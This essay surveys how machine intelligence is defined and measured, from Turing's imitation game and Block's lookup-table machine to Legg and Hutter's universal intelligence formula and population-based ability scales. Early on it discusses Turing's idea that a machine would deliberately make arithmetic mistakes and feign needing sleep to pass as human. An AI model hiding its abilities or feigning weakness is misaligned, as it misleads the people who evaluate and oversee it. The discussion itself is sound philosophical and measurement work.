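In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the best-known test for machine intelligence, which uses a game instead of a scale. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice, which have nothing to do with thinking, but it does not hide abilities that people lack.

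One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer given, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would give it away. He replies that a machine built for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

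In the imitation game, a machine would also have to hide its ability at the other tasks, because it can lose by showing that it is better than everyone. An IQ test would merely give it no credit for this. An interrogator could ask for 200 random digits and count how often a digit immediately repeats. A good generator would produce about 20 repeats, but most people would produce fewer, so the machine would have to do the same. If the conversation lasted three days, the machine would have to pretend to need sleep.

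Experiments with language models suggest that acting like a person strongly affects results on the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk to a person and a model for five minutes and then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it over the real human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose the same model, with the same underlying abilities, 36% of the time.

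Turing saw that the imitation game was one-sided. He wrote that a man who tried to pass as a machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. He then asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different" from human thought. He called this a very strong objection, but answered that if someone builds a machine that plays the game well, "we need not be troubled" by it. That answer is enough for machines that pass, but it leaves open how to judge a machine that thinks in its own way and fails.

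### Seagulls and jets

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) illustrates the objection with a story. Two philosophers on a Nordic island, where the only flying animals are seagulls, try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds and balloons do, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both. They finally agree that a machine can fly if they can never tell it from a seagull when watching the two on separate radar screens.

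The test correctly rules out pebbles and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses would also fail it. A jet would fail partly because it is so much faster than a gull. French concludes that the philosophers' test is for flight as seagulls do it, and that Turing's is for intelligence as people do it.

French accepts that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he argues that no machine could pass a thorough version without having lived as people do. An interrogator could ask how suitable "Flugly" would be as a child's name for a teddy bear, or "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, and compare the answers with those of people questioned beforehand. People's answers depend on many associations they have picked up without noticing. The later *Peeking behind the screen* concludes that the test is too hard and too centred on humans to be a reasonable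 test of general machine intelligence.

This part of the argument now looks weaker than the seagull example. In 2001, Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could answer such questions by counting which words appear together on web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed on even simple ones. But language models learn far more from text than which words occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that learning machines might acquire these associations much as children do when they learn to speak. It also questions whether people agree on the answers as much as French assumes, since at least one of its authors thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear. Still, Jones and Bergen's result does not refute French, because a five-minute conversation is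 a much easier test than the one he had in mind.

The best defence of Turing is that he never said a machine had to pass his test to count as thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, says that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Similarly, someone who breathes without help is alive, but so is a patient on a ventilator. Copeland takes Turing's passage about machines that think very differently from people as proof that he did not intend the game to define thinking, because under that definition such machines could not be thinking at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise notes that favouring humans is a flaw in the test only if passing is a necessary condition.

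French's philosophers also say that failing their test proves nothing, so French and Copeland agree on more than it seems. The seagull story is mainly an argument against treating failure as evidence that a machine does not think, but it is also an argument against making the test a research goal. Hernández-Orallo (2016) writes in *AI Evaluation* that Turing introduced the game as a philosophical device, but that people have treated it as an actual test ever since and have held yearly contests based on it. An engineer who wants to win such a contest has a reason to make a machine worse at arithmetic.

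## Why calculation and memory stopped counting as intelligence

A machine that made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass Turing's test would be hiding a skill that people once took as a sign of genius. Admirers of the mathematicians Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère told stories about the sums these men had done in their heads as children. By the late nineteenth century, people with this talent were performing in variety shows. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston describes how calculation lost its standing as an intellectual activity between about 1800 and 1970.

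### From genius to clerk

Some people looked down on calculation even before that. In the 1750s, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated when Halley's comet would return, and their prediction was about ten times closer than Halley's. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher and mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed their work as more "laborious than deep".

In 1791, the engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight "algebraicists" turned these into lists of additions and subtractions. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic each did about a thousand of these sums a day.

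Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the least intelligent workers. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that if people could do this work without thinking, a machine could do it too. Prony had no measure of intelligence, so his observation is weak evidence about the workers. It is stronger evidence of how well the algebraicists had done their job, since they had left the workers almost nothing to decide.

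Calculation began to look mechanical long before machines could do much of it. Babbage never completed a full-sized calculating engine, and reliable calculating machines did not come into wide use until the 1870s. Daston argues that once these machines arrived, people who calculated came to seem more like machines, while the machines themselves did not seem intelligent.

The work demanded sustained concentration from the people who did it. In 1837, the human computers who prepared Britain's *Nautical Almanac* refused to work an extra hour a day, protesting that their normal hours of tedious concentration were already more than enough. The next year, the Royal Observatory cut its computers' working day from eleven hours to eight. When machines took over the calculation, the strain fell on their operators. A French railway that used punched-card machines in the 1920s limited operators to six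 and a half hours a day, for no more than 14 days in a row each month. Few people admired the clerks who did such work all day, even though psychologists of the period regarded the ability to concentrate on dull work as the highest form of will. One of these psychologists, Théodule Ribot, thought this ability distinguished civilised people from savages and thieves.

Calculation may have stopped counting as intelligence partly because of the low status of the clerks who did it. Employers bought machines mainly to save money, and hired women to operate them because they could pay women less. In 1931, the head of the *Nautical Almanac* recommended keeping its two top posts for men, especially since machines now did most of the calculating. It is hard to tell how much of the work's prestige was lost because of the clerks' status and how much because the work was simple.

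### The AI effect

Legg and Hutter (2006) write in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that people once regarded memory and arithmetic tasks as "defining hallmarks" of human intelligence, but that these tasks are trivial for a machine and so do not test its intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they write more cautiously that the tasks do not appear to test a machine's intelligence "in any meaningful sense".

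Calculation and memory stopped counting as intelligence only in machines. In 1905, the psychologist Alfred Binet included counting coins and remembering digits in the first modern intelligence test, and Wechsler's widely used tests still cover arithmetic and short-term memory. People who do well at these skills tend to do well at others, so the skills remain useful as evidence of intelligence in people.

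The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a program has it. A popular version, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the standard example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves. Legg and Hutter likewise describe chess as largely reducible to "brute force search".

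In 2026, the same argument began about mathematics, which people had considered much safer from machines. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

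The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. The mathematician Terence Tao had already proposed a separate name, "cleverness", for what such systems have. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, he uses the word for the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means, which may include raw computing power or tricks from the training data.

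### Simple methods and narrow skills

One reason people discount a skill is that the program's method is simple. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than six years to cover that many. Kasparov must have played in some other way, so Deep Blue's victory over him did not show that it had the abilities people need for chess.

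Before 1997, someone could reasonably have expected that any machine able to beat the world chess champion would be good at many other things. Deep Blue beat the champion that year but lacked that wider ability, so this person had to give up either the expectation or the belief that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. The sensible choice was to give up the expectation and conclude that playing chess at that level does not require general intelligence.

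The complaint about brute force fits later programs less well. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Players admired its style, but researchers did not go back to treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

Brute force cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a computer can easily check a proof line by line, but finding one may be intractable. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are only 100 symbols long. No computer could try them all, let alone all texts as long as Alpöge's proof. Whatever found the proof must have been very good at ignoring unpromising routes.

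A language model does little besides multiply and add, but the model as a whole is not simple, because it uses billions of numbers learned in training and nobody can summarise what they do in a few lines. The toy generator that produced 7, 6, 1, 8 is simple as a whole, because its one-line rule describes everything it does.

A better objection to AlphaZero is that its skill does not transfer beyond board games. Binet had made much the same point about people. In the 1890s, he tested two calculating prodigies and compared one with four cashiers from a Paris department store. The prodigy was better than all four at problems with many digits, but the best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers. Binet concluded that prodigies had exceptional memory and attention for numbers but were otherwise unremarkable.

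The objection that a skill doesn't transfer to other tasks applies equally to prodigies and programs, so it is hard to call it a prejudice against machines. It also fits Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. But it counts against a narrow system rather than the skill itself. Claude can also write software and discuss history, so the objection doesn't apply to its mathematics.

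### A machine that looks up every reply

Another reason to discount a skill is that the designers did the thinking. The philosopher Ned Block made the most influential argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) notes that Claude Shannon and the AI pioneer John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956.

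Block begins with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time. A large team of programmers, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, picks out the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly and stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

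This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but all of it comes from the other grandmaster. We would stop admiring Jones as soon as we found out, without having changed what we mean by "intelligent".

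By this argument, a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. The argument also doesn't credit designers with everything their machines do. If a machine could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents helped. One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the nature of the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

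The most common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what "intelligence" means.

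Shieber accepts this but asks what a test can show about machines that could actually exist. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, a word carries about five bits, and people speak about 200 words a minute. That comes to 16.7 bits a second, so a table that covers every conversation of *t* seconds needs roughly

2^(16.7*t*)

entries. Each additional second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Even a machine that used the whole universe for storage would run out of replies in less than a minute.

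A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for the time signals need to cross a large machine, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could keep going for less than six seconds. If a system repeatedly passes longer tests on unpredictable topics, a judge can therefore know, without opening it, that it is doing something other than looking up complete replies.

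Many philosophers have argued that efficiency is part of what makes a system intelligent. As Aaronson explains their view, a compact program that could converse like a person would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason, because there is no other way to fit so much behaviour into so little space. Aaronson finds this interesting but hesitates to accept that a program's size could determine whether it has a mind.

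Block objects that anyone who adds an efficiency condition has already admitted that the process matters. The condition might also exclude people if it requires that the resources a system needs never grow exponentially with the length of the task, since human minds may cope only because their tasks are short.

Block's argument succeeds against a definition of intelligence that mentions only behaviour. Shieber's calculation is more useful for judging real machines, because it shows when their behaviour is good evidence about the process that produces it.

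The designer objection is weaker when a program produces something its designers did not think of. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, so the program was not repeating their moves the way Jones repeated the grandmasters' moves. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge clearly contributed to the proof, but it would be odd to say he had already done all the thinking.

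### Who has to understand

The objection that nothing is understood can mean that either the reader or the machine doesn't understand. De Toffoli and Duede are concerned with the reader. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of the proof would fill 60,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

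This is a legitimate complaint about the proof, and mathematicians made similar ones in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. But the complaint is little evidence about the intelligence of whatever found the proof, because a brilliant mathematician could also write something that nobody else can follow.

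Whether the machine understands is a separate question, which we can test by asking it to explain its steps, apply the idea to a different problem or find a mistake in a false proof. A pocket calculator fails all of these tests, and a language model may pass some. If a model passes them all and someone still insists that it understands nothing, it is hard to see what evidence could change that person's mind. Anyone who says a machine can prove great theorems without understanding them also has to explain why proving a theorem is evidence of understanding in a person.

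### Keeping the word for people

Perhaps people discount these skills simply because they want to remain special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a test of a related idea by psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. About 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

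The researchers also expected lower ratings for attributes that people share with AI, including logic, memory and computation, but did not find them. The study therefore supports only half of the suspicion. People who feel challenged by machines may emphasise other qualities, but they did not downgrade the skills that machines have. The ratings were also about being human rather than intelligence, so people could consider logic no less human than before and still doubt that it makes a machine intelligent.

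A better sign of bias is a standard that someone applies only to machines, or adopts only after a machine has met the previous one. The history of calculation gives mixed evidence of such bias. D'Alembert looked down on calculation when people did it by hand, so fear of machines cannot have been the original reason for dismissing it. But some people later dismissed it because low-paid clerks or machines could do it.

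### The generator and the detector

The random-number program and the smoke detector are much easier cases than Claude. Each uses a simple method for one narrow task and cannot apply its skill to anything else. These are good reasons to deny that they are intelligent, and the same reasons apply to people. Someone who could only recite random digits or only notice smoke would not seem intelligent either.

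The objections to brute force and stored answers do not apply, because both machines do very little work and the generator contains no list of digits that a programmer thought of. But the machines' designers did solve the whole problem in advance. The objection about understanding is true but adds little, because there is nothing to understand in either task.

Random digit generators and smoke detectors are also extremely efficient, so efficiency is not enough for intelligence. A compact program that could hold a conversation would be impressive because nobody knows a short rule for doing so. Generating random digits takes only a short rule, and detecting smoke takes only a sensor with a threshold, so a compact machine that does either is not evidence of concepts or reasoning.

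Discounting machines because they make no effort would be a bias. We may admire people for their effort, but a machine that did the same job with more difficulty would not be more intelligent.

Some kinds of sustained attention may take a great deal of intelligence, such as keeping track of a complicated plan for a week and noticing when it has stopped making sense. A smoke detector never gets distracted, but this shows only that watching for one known signal takes no intelligence. Similarly, Prony's workers showed that addition takes little thought once someone has decided what to add, but Prony still needed the algebraicists to make that decision.

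## Formal measures of intelligence with no human ceiling

The best reason to deny that the random-number program and the smoke detector are intelligent is that each can do only one narrow thing. That reason doesn't refer to people, so it should be possible to define intelligence without referring to them. Legg and Hutter tried to do this by writing a formula for their definition of intelligence, which is success at goals in a wide range of environments.

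### The formula

Universal intelligence, written Υ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a night watch. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

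K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

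The formula doesn't refer to people, so an environment counts even if no person could succeed in it. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. They are confident that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since it fails at everything except chess. A program that only remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. An agent that acts at random would score lowest, apart from agents that try to fail.

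The highest possible universal intelligence score does not depend on human ability. It is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

### A toy case

Suppose there were only three environments. One rewards digits that pass a set of statistical tests, one rewards continuing number patterns, and one rewards getting through a maze. A random generator produces digits in all three, while a learner adapts to each.

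| Environment | Program length | Weight | Generator's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Number patterns | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.128 | 0.101 |

The generator scores higher overall, although it does much worse in two of the three environments. The maze hardly affects the total, because even a perfect score there would add less than 0.001.

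If the random-digit environment instead takes 5 bits and the number patterns take 3, the generator's total falls to 0.044 and the learner's rises to 0.120, which puts the learner well ahead.

Program lengths can differ in this way because they depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure them on a reference machine, an idealised computer that determines what each string of bits does as a program. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator. That difference is trivial for a program of a million bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and here two bits were enough to reverse the result.

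Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice can produce almost any scores if the machine is unrestricted. In one example environment, one first move brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, in effect by making all other programs about ten bits longer. Agents that happen to make the rewarded first move then score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001.

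With other machines, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One could require short translations to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid any choice by weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. The formula therefore still depends on a choice that people have to make, even though it does not mention people. Someone who thinks random digits deserve little credit can choose a machine on which the random-digit environment has a long program.

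### Where unpredictability earns reward

Many environments contain an opponent. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. One wins the stake if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ switches between heads and tails 60% of the time. An opponent who notices will bet on a switch every time, winning 60% of the rounds and losing 40%. The predictable player loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the stake per round on average, or $20 over 100 rounds at a dollar each. Most untrained people are about this predictable when they make up coin tosses, so they would face similar losses.

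Tossing a fair coin would prevent these losses but gain nothing from a weak opponent. The best strategy is therefore to look for patterns, and to randomise when the opponent is at least as good at finding them, much as the rats did against the computer.

The kind of randomness a player uses also matters. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that only truly random choices are safe against every opponent, because an opponent with enough computing power can beat pseudorandom ones. No real computer has enough to try every seed of a good generator, but universal intelligence weights an environment by the length of its program, not its running time. An opponent that very slowly tries every seed can therefore have a short program and a substantial weight. Against this opponent, a player rolling a die would do better in the long run than one using the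 best cryptographic generator, even though no practical test could tell their outputs apart.

### Hibbard's prediction game

Hibbard studies a version of matching pennies between programs. In each round, a predictor and an evader both choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the choices match; otherwise the evader wins. Each sees the other's choice only afterwards.

For any limit on the evaders' computing time, there is a predictor that eventually beats all of them. In each round, it runs every program up to a certain length and discards those that don't fit the evader's choices so far. It then uses the next output of the first remaining program as its prediction. A wrong program can cause only one wrong prediction before it is discarded, so the predictor eventually settles on the right rule or one that gives the same results. Reversing all its outputs produces an evader that escapes every predictor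 with the same limit. The side with a large enough advantage in computing power can therefore always win.

The method is too slow to use in practice, so Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs that recorded their opponent's habits in a table. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Under a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it, but more frequent random choices prevented this.

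Hibbard later turned the game into a measure of intelligence in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. He objected that Legg and Hutter's formula gives less credit for complex environments, though these are usually harder, and that it counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. His measure is the highest level at which an agent learns to predict every evader, which means that after some round the agent never makes another mistake.

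In the simpler version, an evader's level is the number of internal states it can be in. With one state, only four evaders are possible: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one repeats the agent's last choice and one reverses it. Two states allow 256 possible sets of rules, and 16 states allow about 10⁴⁸. The toy generator that began 7, 6, 1, 8 has 16 states, so an agent at level 16 would learn to predict it. There is no highest level, and agents at the same level can differ in how quickly they learn.

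A truly random player would score zero because it never stops making mistakes. A person would probably score zero too. Most people could soon work out what the four simplest evaders were doing, but even level 1 requires playing forever without a lapse, which nobody could do. Hibbard suggests that researchers might instead let an agent pass if it predicts some fraction of the rounds between half and all of them. People would do much better under that rule.

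The original measure ranks evaders by comparing their running times with a particular list of mathematical functions. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, call this list somewhat arbitrary and propose other ways to measure how fast the running times grow. Some use number systems that include infinitely large numbers. Others use big-O notation, which computer scientists use to group programs by how quickly their running times grow. These big-O measures sort agents into categories without giving each a number.

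No program can calculate any of these ratings, and no general method can even tell which of two agents ranks higher under the original measure. For example, an agent might play badly until some other program stops running, and well from then on. Rating that agent requires knowing whether the other program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can answer such questions.

Alexander and Hibbard suggest that the game could also rate an artificial general intelligence, if someone told it to play. They concede that the rating would be approximate, since a system could be very intelligent in other ways but bad at predicting sequences.

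### Where steadiness earns reward

An agent also needs patience to score well on Legg and Hutter's formula. One of their examples is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives none and sliding down gives a large one. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting for the same two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

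The usual way to add up rewards over time is to count later ones for less. If their value falls by 5% per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth only 0.6% of an immediate one, and it makes little sense to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject such a limit because any planning horizon is too short for some tasks. Their formula lets each environment set the timing of rewards and requires only that the total never exceed 1.

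An environment can therefore give no reward for a billion steps and then give all of it for pressing a button when a light comes on. Its program can be quite short, because writing "2 to the power 30" (about a billion) takes only a few more bits than writing "10", although each extra bit still halves the environment's weight. An agent whose attention fades after half an hour would lose reward in every such environment, while a smoke detector would earn reward only in those where the signal was smoke.

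Steadiness can add only a limited amount to an agent's score. Leike and Hutter, who do discount later rewards, note that an agent could score well by memorising what AIXI would do for enough steps and then doing anything at all, because almost no reward would remain to lose. The number of steps needed depends on the discount. With the 5% rate, 0.6% of the total value remains after 100 steps and practically nothing after 1,000. Legg and Hutter also considered dividing the reward at step *i* by *i*², which leaves about 0.6% after 100 steps too, but 0.06% after 1,000. The value of keeping watch for a week therefore depends on how people choose to weight time, much as the value of random digits depends on the reference machine.

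### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and it may be impossible to tell whether some of them will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Under the strictest definition, a sequence is random only if it has no regularities of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so researchers use a finite set of tests. But if those tests were the definition, someone could design a sequence that had a simple pattern but passed them all, and it would count as random. The reply is a convincing defence of the definition, but comparing actual agents still requires a substitute for K.

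The computer scientist Leonid Levin provided one by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This can be calculated, because programs that run for too long drop out of the comparison. José Hernández-Orallo used it to build the C-Test, which contains questions such as these, as Legg and Hutter report:

| Complexity | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
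| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

The harder example combines two sequences. One goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other goes forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g). *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) reports that scores on the test are closely related to IQ.

Unlike in an IQ test, a question's difficulty comes from the question itself, not from how many people answer it correctly. A question that nobody could answer might have a complexity of 40 or 400, and a machine that answered it would get a definite score. The test leaves out random generation, because every question has one clearly simplest answer and unpredictable answers are wrong. It also leaves out keeping watch for long periods, because it has no events to watch for.

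*Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, proposes a test in which the agent acts and receives rewards. The environments become harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time, and a longer test gives a better estimate. Random actions earn zero on average, so an agent can't score merely by being active. Hibbard objects that the test uses a finite number of environments and so cannot distinguish between agents above some level. The test therefore still has a ceiling, though not one set by human ability.

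Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people on a simplified version in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). They found no clear difference between people's scores and those of Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm that nobody would call as intelligent as a person. This fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that people might not do especially well in abstract environments. But it could also mean that a short test with very simple environments misses most of what people are good at.

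### Scales based on the world's population

Newer scales describe what a task demands without generating artificial environments. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates questions from ordinary tests and AI benchmarks from 0 to 5 on many kinds of demand, such as reasoning and knowledge of science. A system's ability on one kind of demand is the level at which it would succeed half the time if the question demanded less in every other respect. *Scales++* (2025), which uses a language model to assign the ratings, lists 16 of the demands. The list includes "attention and scan" but nothing about being unpredictable. The questions are also written, so they reveal little about a system's ability to keep watch for hours.

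Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want each level to correspond to a share of the world's population. If a share *p* of all people would succeed at a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where the base B can differ between kinds of demand. With a base of 10, one person in ten could answer a question at level 1 and one in 100,000 could answer a question at level 5. Few tests have a sample of the whole world, so the researchers give a language model the question, the success rate in the original sample and a description of both populations. The model then estimates the worldwide rate, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

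This scale brings back the human ceiling. If only one of the world's roughly eight billion people could answer a question, its level would be about 9.9. If nobody could, *p* would be zero and the level infinite. The ratings in use stop earlier, at "5+", so a question that one person in a million can answer would get the same rating as one that nobody can.

The researchers have a good reason to refer to people. Without a common reference, they could not compare the length of a list someone can remember with that person's ability to judge what they know. Romero and colleagues mention horsepower, which lets people compare the power of a mill with that of a light bulb. But horsepower is a fixed amount of work per second, so an engine can have 500 horsepower even though no horse does. A scale based on the share of people who can do a task cannot be extended in the same way, because that share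 cannot fall below zero.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) avoids part of the problem. The top level of its scale, 5, is for demands that only a small minority of people would meet, but the levels do not represent fixed shares of the population. The method relies only on their order and on demand growing by a constant factor from one level to the next, so someone could add a sixth level for demands that nobody meets. The lack of such a level makes sense for a tool that describes jobs people already do.

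### Is there a best agent at all?

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to undermine any universal measure of intelligence. The theorem shows that no method is better than any other on average over all possible problems, if all of them count equally. For every environment that rewards turning left, another rewards turning right, so whatever an agent gains in one it loses in the other.

Legg and Hutter answer that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their formula because the formula gives environments different weights. Hernández-Orallo adds that the theorem requires a problem and its exact opposite to be equally likely, which is implausible in the real world, where physical laws and living things produce regular problems much more often than patternless ones. However, Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a no-free-lunch result for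 a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure, and argued that the reference machine needs restrictions to keep the measure unbiased.

Leike and Hutter prove that, in the full set of environments, any two agents that behave differently are each favoured by some environment. So no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Any ranking has to come from the weights given to the environments, so those weights need a good justification.

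Not everyone accepts Occam's razor as that justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with programs of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments have longer programs.

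Among tasks that people cannot do, matching pennies against a tireless opponent and waiting a billion steps for a light both have fairly short programs, so they could count heavily. Predicting the shape of a protein probably needs a much longer program to describe the chemistry, so it would count for almost nothing. Yet most people would say that the protein task takes more intelligence.

A more basic complaint is that reward in arbitrary environments is not what anyone means by intelligence. Most of the environments in the sum are abstract sets of rules that nobody will ever encounter. People who call someone intelligent are thinking of situations that matter to them, and they would not change their minds if they learned that the person was bad at a pointless game.

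Legg and Hutter reply that they started from definitions by psychologists and other experts and formalised them step by step. They also argue that, whatever people called the quality being measured, an agent with a very high score would clearly be powerful and adaptable, because it would have to succeed in most simple environments and many complex ones.

This is a good defence of very high scores, at least with a sensible reference machine. It is much weaker for low and middling scores, which an agent can get in many ways, including by excelling at one task that has a short program. In the toy case, the generator scored higher than the learner on one machine and lower on another, and the formula does not determine which machine to use.

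## Should definitions include abilities that humans lack?

Universal intelligence covers every task that a computer can simulate, but its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Most researchers who define intelligence choose a smaller set of tasks, but they disagree about whether it should include tasks that people can't do.

### Tasks that people do not notice

LeCun thinks people believe their intelligence is general only because they judge it by the tasks they can imagine. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he compares what they cannot imagine to heat. Physicists can describe a container of gas by its volume, pressure and temperature, but a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. People lump the missing detail together and call it heat. LeCun thinks it very possible that the molecules' movements have a strong structure that people are not wired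 to perceive.

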